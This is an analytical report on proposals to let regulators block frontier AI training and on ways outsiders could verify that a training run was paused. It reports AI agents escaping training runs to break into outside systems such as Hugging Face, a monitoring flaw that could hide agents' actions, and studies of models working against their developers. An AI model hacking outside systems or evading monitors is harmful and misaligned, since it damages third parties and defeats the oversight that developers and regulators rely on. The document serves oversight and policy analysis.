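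The power to block training goes well beyond what Amodei proposed earlier. In June, he argued that the government should block or reverse the *release* of models that failed safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In October, Anthropic was circulating a weaker draft bill in Congress. It let only the Commerce Department act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars of damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the draft barred every other federal agency from suspending a model's development or use.

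Such a test would be almost useless before pretraining, because nobody can show that a model that doesn't exist yet poses an imminent threat to 50 people. It might work for an RL run whose agents had already started attacking a hospital, but by then the developer should have stopped the run on its own initiative.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised to revise the section on state laws. He said the draft put the company's older proposals into legal language, and that some of Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to include. thezvi quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable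 and Troubling* and rejects it, because circulating a weak bill shows Congress what the company will settle for. That seems right. Until Anthropic circulates a bill that includes the power to block training, lawmakers have two different accounts of what it wants.

### OpenAI's proposal and the bills in Congress

OpenAI's September call for national rules was less specific about who could stop a training run. Lehane asked for mandatory requirements based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. If a model broke into an outside organisation's systems during development or testing and accessed or altered protected data, the developer would also have to notify that organisation promptly. This would close part of the reporting gap in SB 53, because the duty would apply even if nobody was hurt.

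Lehane also wants governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, and says safety should come first if a developer can't meet them without slowing down. He doesn't say whether an official could enforce this against an unwilling company. OpenAI's essay of 30 November proposes shared limits on capability but, according to Diario TI, gives the government no specific role.

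In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would require large developers to have licensed auditors check every six months whether they follow their own safety plans. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that broke its plan for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with the $1 million that SB 53 might allow. In return, for three years states could not regulate how companies build AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

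Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act includes an emergency shutdown power and much broader authority to write rules than Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers Anthropic's version weaker on both counts but "pretty reasonable" overall. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban superintelligent AI. None of these proposals is law.

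### Whether regulators could use such a power well

Terry reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic. One objection is that officials aren't competent to judge frontier models. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also thinks the rules would protect incumbents that can afford large legal teams.

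The worry about competence is reasonable, because even developers can't predict very well what a model will be able to do before they train it. A regulator asked to approve a pretraining run based on such forecasts would often be guessing. But it could check whether the company had secured its cluster, had working monitors and had written down the results that would make it stop. It could refuse a run that lacked any of these without forecasting capability. Capability is easier to judge at a checkpoint or before a large RL run, so a power to block training would work best at those points.

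The argument about incumbents is weaker. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, for instance by exempting developers with low revenue or training costs. A start-up that isn't training a frontier model would have nothing to file under his plan. The rules could still burden a new company that tried to reach the frontier, although such a company would already need billions of dollars for chips.

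A competent regulator might also abuse its power. Bullock suggests that a president who disliked a particular AI company could misuse an emergency shutdown, and Anthropic has reason to fear this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February. Requiring a judge's approval reduces that danger but takes time. A law could let an agency stop a run for a few days on its own but require court approval to extend the stop. Developers can resume from a checkpoint, so a short, mistaken stop would harm them far less than a mistaken refusal lasting months.

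thezvi has the opposite fear, that companies will meet the requirements on paper. He supports independent audits of risk assessments but doubts that anyone can specify a report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. Bullock, quoted by Diario TI, argues that Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive writes. Licensed testers and embedded evaluators would help with this, provided that the regulator could act on what they found.

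### Delay and foreign competition

A system of approvals could also slow development, sometimes for no benefit. Suppose an agency took 30 days for each review and a developer needed reviews before pretraining, before its largest RL run and before internal use. If work stopped during each review, every generation would take 90 days longer. But if the developer submitted each assessment 30 days before it wanted to start the next step, the reviews would cause no delay unless they found a fault or the agency fell behind. Congress would have to decide what happens when the agency misses its deadline, since automatic approval could let a dangerous run through and automatic refusal would penalize careful developers for the agency's backlog.

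Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn against slowing AI lightly, because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. They still think the government should prepare to slow automated AI research, starting with measures that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. By that standard, notifying the government of a planned training run is easy to justify, while a compulsory 90-day wait needs stronger evidence.

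Lawmaking is also slow compared with AI progress. According to The Indian Express, Amodei conceded this in September, and it's why he also wanted companies to set standards voluntarily. A capability threshold written into a statute could be out of date within a year. His plan partly avoids this by having an agency set the thresholds, but the agency can't start until Congress acts. Anthropic intends to begin its next pretraining run in January.

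The most politically powerful objection is that China would catch up. A national law would bind every US company, but it couldn't control training in China. Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers by other means, and he supports three bills that lawmakers may add to this year's defence legislation. They would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. OpenAI also supports the bills. Diario TI reports that the US has already introduced new rules on remote access to chips, which led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia.

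Amodei estimates that US models are sometimes six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, the US can keep its lead through safety reviews that take weeks, and probably through a 60–90 day limit on one use of a new model. Keeping it through repeated long stops would be harder if export controls failed. thezvi thinks the US lead is safer than Amodei suggests and that competition with China is not a strong objection to moderate rules.

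Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some AI safety experts expect the plan won't stop the most dangerous advances. Whether they are right would depend largely on where the agency set the thresholds. Thresholds just beyond today's models could delay the next generation until safeguards improved, but much higher ones might never block a training run.

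## Can outsiders check that a run was held?

For now, outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word for it. Anthropic says it moved pretraining from November to January, but the company is the only source for both dates. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin.

In the filing for its share sale on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay Amodei announced in November, which seems likely. A company can face legal action over a false statement in such a filing, so the disclosure is decent evidence that Anthropic delayed something, but outsiders still can't tell by how much.

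### What an announcement leaves open

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* called the delay described in the filing a pause in training, although Anthropic had only postponed a run that hadn't begun. To check a hold, an outsider needs to know which run it covers, how much compute the developer had planned for that run, when the run would have started, what else may use the chips in the meantime, and what result will end the hold. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published some of this, but neither has said how much compute its held run was going to use.

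A developer could claim to have kept its promise to delay a run while training the model under another name. Suppose Model C would take 16 weeks to pretrain on the whole cluster, and on 1 November the developer announces that it won't start for six weeks. On the same day, a research team starts a "data experiment" on 30% of the chips, using C's design and data. By mid-December, the experiment has done the equivalent of 1.8 weeks of training on the whole cluster, or about 11% of C's total. The developer then renames the latest checkpoint Model C and continues training it on the whole cluster.

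The announcement was accurate because no run called C existed during the six weeks. However, the real delay was only 4.2 weeks. The other 70% of the chips could have done RL on the previous model, which the promise did not cover.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did this. Smaller experiments during a hold can be legitimate, and Anthropic says openly that its own will recover some of the lost time. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether any weights trained during the hold end up in the next model. A promise to limit the compute of every new run would be harder to evade than a promise about one named model.

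Outsiders could check such a promise in several ways.

| Method | What it could show about a held run | Access needed | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute records | Which jobs used how many chips, and when | Logs for every cluster, plus power and cloud bills | Apparently not to confirm a hold |
| Watching data centres | Whether a site is busy | None inside the company | Possible, but a weak test of a partial hold |
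| Chip-level records | Whether chips did the work the developer claims | Tamper-resistant hardware and a full list of chips | Apparently not at any frontier developer |
| Embedded evaluators | What happened in a run and what staff had planned | Checkpoints, code, internal messages and staff | At OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly for other questions |
| Incident reports | That a model was active on a certain date | Disclosure by the developer or a victim | Yes, though often late |
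| Staff disclosures | Whether a run continued under another name | A safe way to talk to outsiders | Some staff have legal protection |

### Compute records

The software that assigns a cluster's chips to jobs can log which chips each job used and when. With a complete log, an auditor would quickly find the disguised run in the example. If the cluster had 100,000 chips, the "experiment" would have used 1.26 million chip-days in six weeks, far more than a small trial normally uses.

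The log has to cover every cluster, because a developer could move the run to rented chips elsewhere. An auditor could compare the totals with electricity bills and cloud providers' invoices. Job labels are less reliable, because the developer writes them. A large pretraining run is still hard to disguise, since it keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in step for weeks. An RL run is easier to hide, because much of its compute may go to generating the model's attempts, which can look a lot like serving customers.

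OpenAI's Control Room already gives research jobs unique IDs, so part of the record exists, but the system covers little of pretraining. OpenAI doesn't appear to have let an outsider use the system to confirm a pause. Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

### Data centres and chips

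An observer with no access can get some evidence of a hold from a data centre's power use and cooling. If a site built for training used almost no power for six weeks, that would be good evidence. But developers give idle chips other work, so a site's power use may hardly change when one run stops. The holds of 2026 were all partial, which is the hardest kind to detect from outside.

Chip-level verification would check training more directly. Each chip would keep a signed record of its work, including an occasional digital fingerprint of the weights it was training. The developer would later hand over the data and code for a short stretch of a run, and a verifier would repeat that stretch and check that it produced the same fingerprint.

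A verifier can inspect a random sample of chips instead of all of them. If a hidden run used 5% of the chips, a sample of 60 would include at least one chip from the run about 95% of the time. If it used 1%, the same chance of detection would require a sample of about 300. These figures hold only if the verifier has a complete list of chips and nobody can alter the records. Meeting those conditions would take a lot of work, which might be worthwhile for an agreement between rival countries. For a six-week delay at one company, an auditor with job logs and invoices would do nearly as well and could start much sooner.

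### The assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. All four will study models' behaviour or the company's safeguards, and some will see records that could also show whether a run had stopped.

The most relevant work is METR's planned search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI will let METR sample checkpoints, the model's attempts during training and testing, and monitoring records. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors but haven't settled its scope.

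If these records are dated, a gap in them could support OpenAI's account of its August hold. But OpenAI hasn't said whether METR will examine the run it held back. Even if METR does, that run's records wouldn't show whether the idle chips went to a different one. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

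Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and see the results of RL runs, including rewards and any available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has this access only for agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

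Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which will cover how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models and help monitor training runs. It may well know whether a given run is active, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

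Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, quotes an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be especially useful for checking a hold, because staff are likely to discuss which jobs they are running and why. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

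thezvi welcomes the four agreements but notes that none of them has an assessor check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A promise to hold a run is one of those commitments, so OpenAI could give the assessors everything it has agreed to and the public still wouldn't know whether it had kept that promise.

### The evaluators at Anthropic

In mid-October, Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The team cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

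Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. A team with these rights would be well placed to check whether a run had been postponed, because it could ask the pretraining staff what they had planned for November and what they were doing instead.

Tech Trenches dates METR's investigation inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so it ended just before pretraining was due to begin in November. It is unclear whether the team stayed on, and METR doesn't appear to have confirmed the delay publicly. Anthropic also hasn't said that anyone outside the company will check its 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. An evaluator would need logs of every job that used the model during those days, and would have to judge which jobs were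 really safety work.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio would learn little from that review about when a training run started. Anthropic is still working out its arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business.

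Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic let METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report assessed the risks of misaligned agents inside the companies and did not aim to verify decisions about training.

### What happened when outsiders reviewed OpenAI's monitoring

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published a summary of a pilot review at OpenAI. Each had sent one researcher, and OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's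 AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

An auditor who relies on the same monitoring records to check a pause could be misled by the same kind of gap. The two outside reviewers worked with OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, during its first pause, but their job was to test its monitoring.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, though they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

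In their separate investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts and received a more complete set only on the last visit. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Checking whether one run had stopped should require much less reading, but an auditor would still have to look for missing records.

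### Incident reports and staff

An incident report can contradict a claim that training had stopped. If an agent escapes from a training run on 20 September, that run was active that day. But a lack of incidents doesn't confirm a hold, since most runs probably never produce a reportable incident.

Reports can also take months to appear, as Google's did. Victims sometimes notice first, as Hugging Face did, but they may not know whose model attacked them. Transluce found attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website, according to KTVU. The attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them to the company. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations since July about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. Even a complete list of such incidents would show only some of the dates on which models were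 active.

Staff can know far more. The engineer who renamed the checkpoint in the earlier example could explain exactly what had happened without any special technology. California's SB 53 protects some employees who tell the authorities about breaches of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But it covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude a pretraining engineer. Breaking a voluntary pause also might not count as either a breach or such a danger. If the company had told investors about the pause, the engineer could also go to the securities regulator.

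The assessors at OpenAI are poorly placed to receive confidential tips. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees also can't be confident that OpenAI will tolerate informal contact. It recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they will probably make other employees more cautious. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, which would help.

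### Confidentiality, security and dependence

Both companies worry that embedded evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. In October they were discussing whether their own employees should watch evaluators at work and whether to bar evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. METR already keeps its Anthropic team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

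The concern is legitimate, but secrets and safety evidence often overlap. METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

Confidentiality is a much weaker reason to refuse a check on a hold. An auditor could confirm that no run above an agreed size began before a certain date, and that no weights trained during the hold went into the next model. Neither statement would reveal the model's design or the size of the cluster.

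An auditor could read job logs and power bills without getting access to the model's weights. This matters for security because every additional person with access to the weights is another possible route for theft, and Anthropic delayed its run partly to prevent theft. The auditor could read these records on the company's premises, using its devices, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI's code.

The assessors' dependence on the companies is harder to fix. The developer chooses its assessors, decides how much they see, and can decline to invite them back. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. When METR and Redwood wrote and redacted their Hugging Face report, they have acknowledged, they considered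 the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, but an auditor who has to consider future invitations is not fully independent.

Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish as late as 5 October, according to people familiar with the talks cited by the Indian Express, although Anthropic's position seemed to have softened within days. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text.

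METR has published unwelcome findings about both companies, and its current terms at Anthropic protect its right to do so. This is a good reply to the charge that these evaluators are captive, but the terms come from Anthropic. Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and they are backed by an authority that can compel the bank to act, while METR has no such backing.

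### Whether any outsider can veto a run

No outside evaluator appears to have the power to stop a training run at OpenAI or Anthropic, or to prevent one from restarting. The companies sign off on their own runs, regulators have no express power to block a run, and no judge has ruled on California's case against OpenAI. METR can publish a critical report and hope that staff, customers or lawmakers react.

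A developer could give an assessor more power without waiting for Congress by promising in a contract not to resume a held run until the assessor had confirmed specific repairs. The contract could include a deadline so that a slow review didn't block the run indefinitely. OpenAI does not appear to have made such a promise before it restarted training on 1 October.
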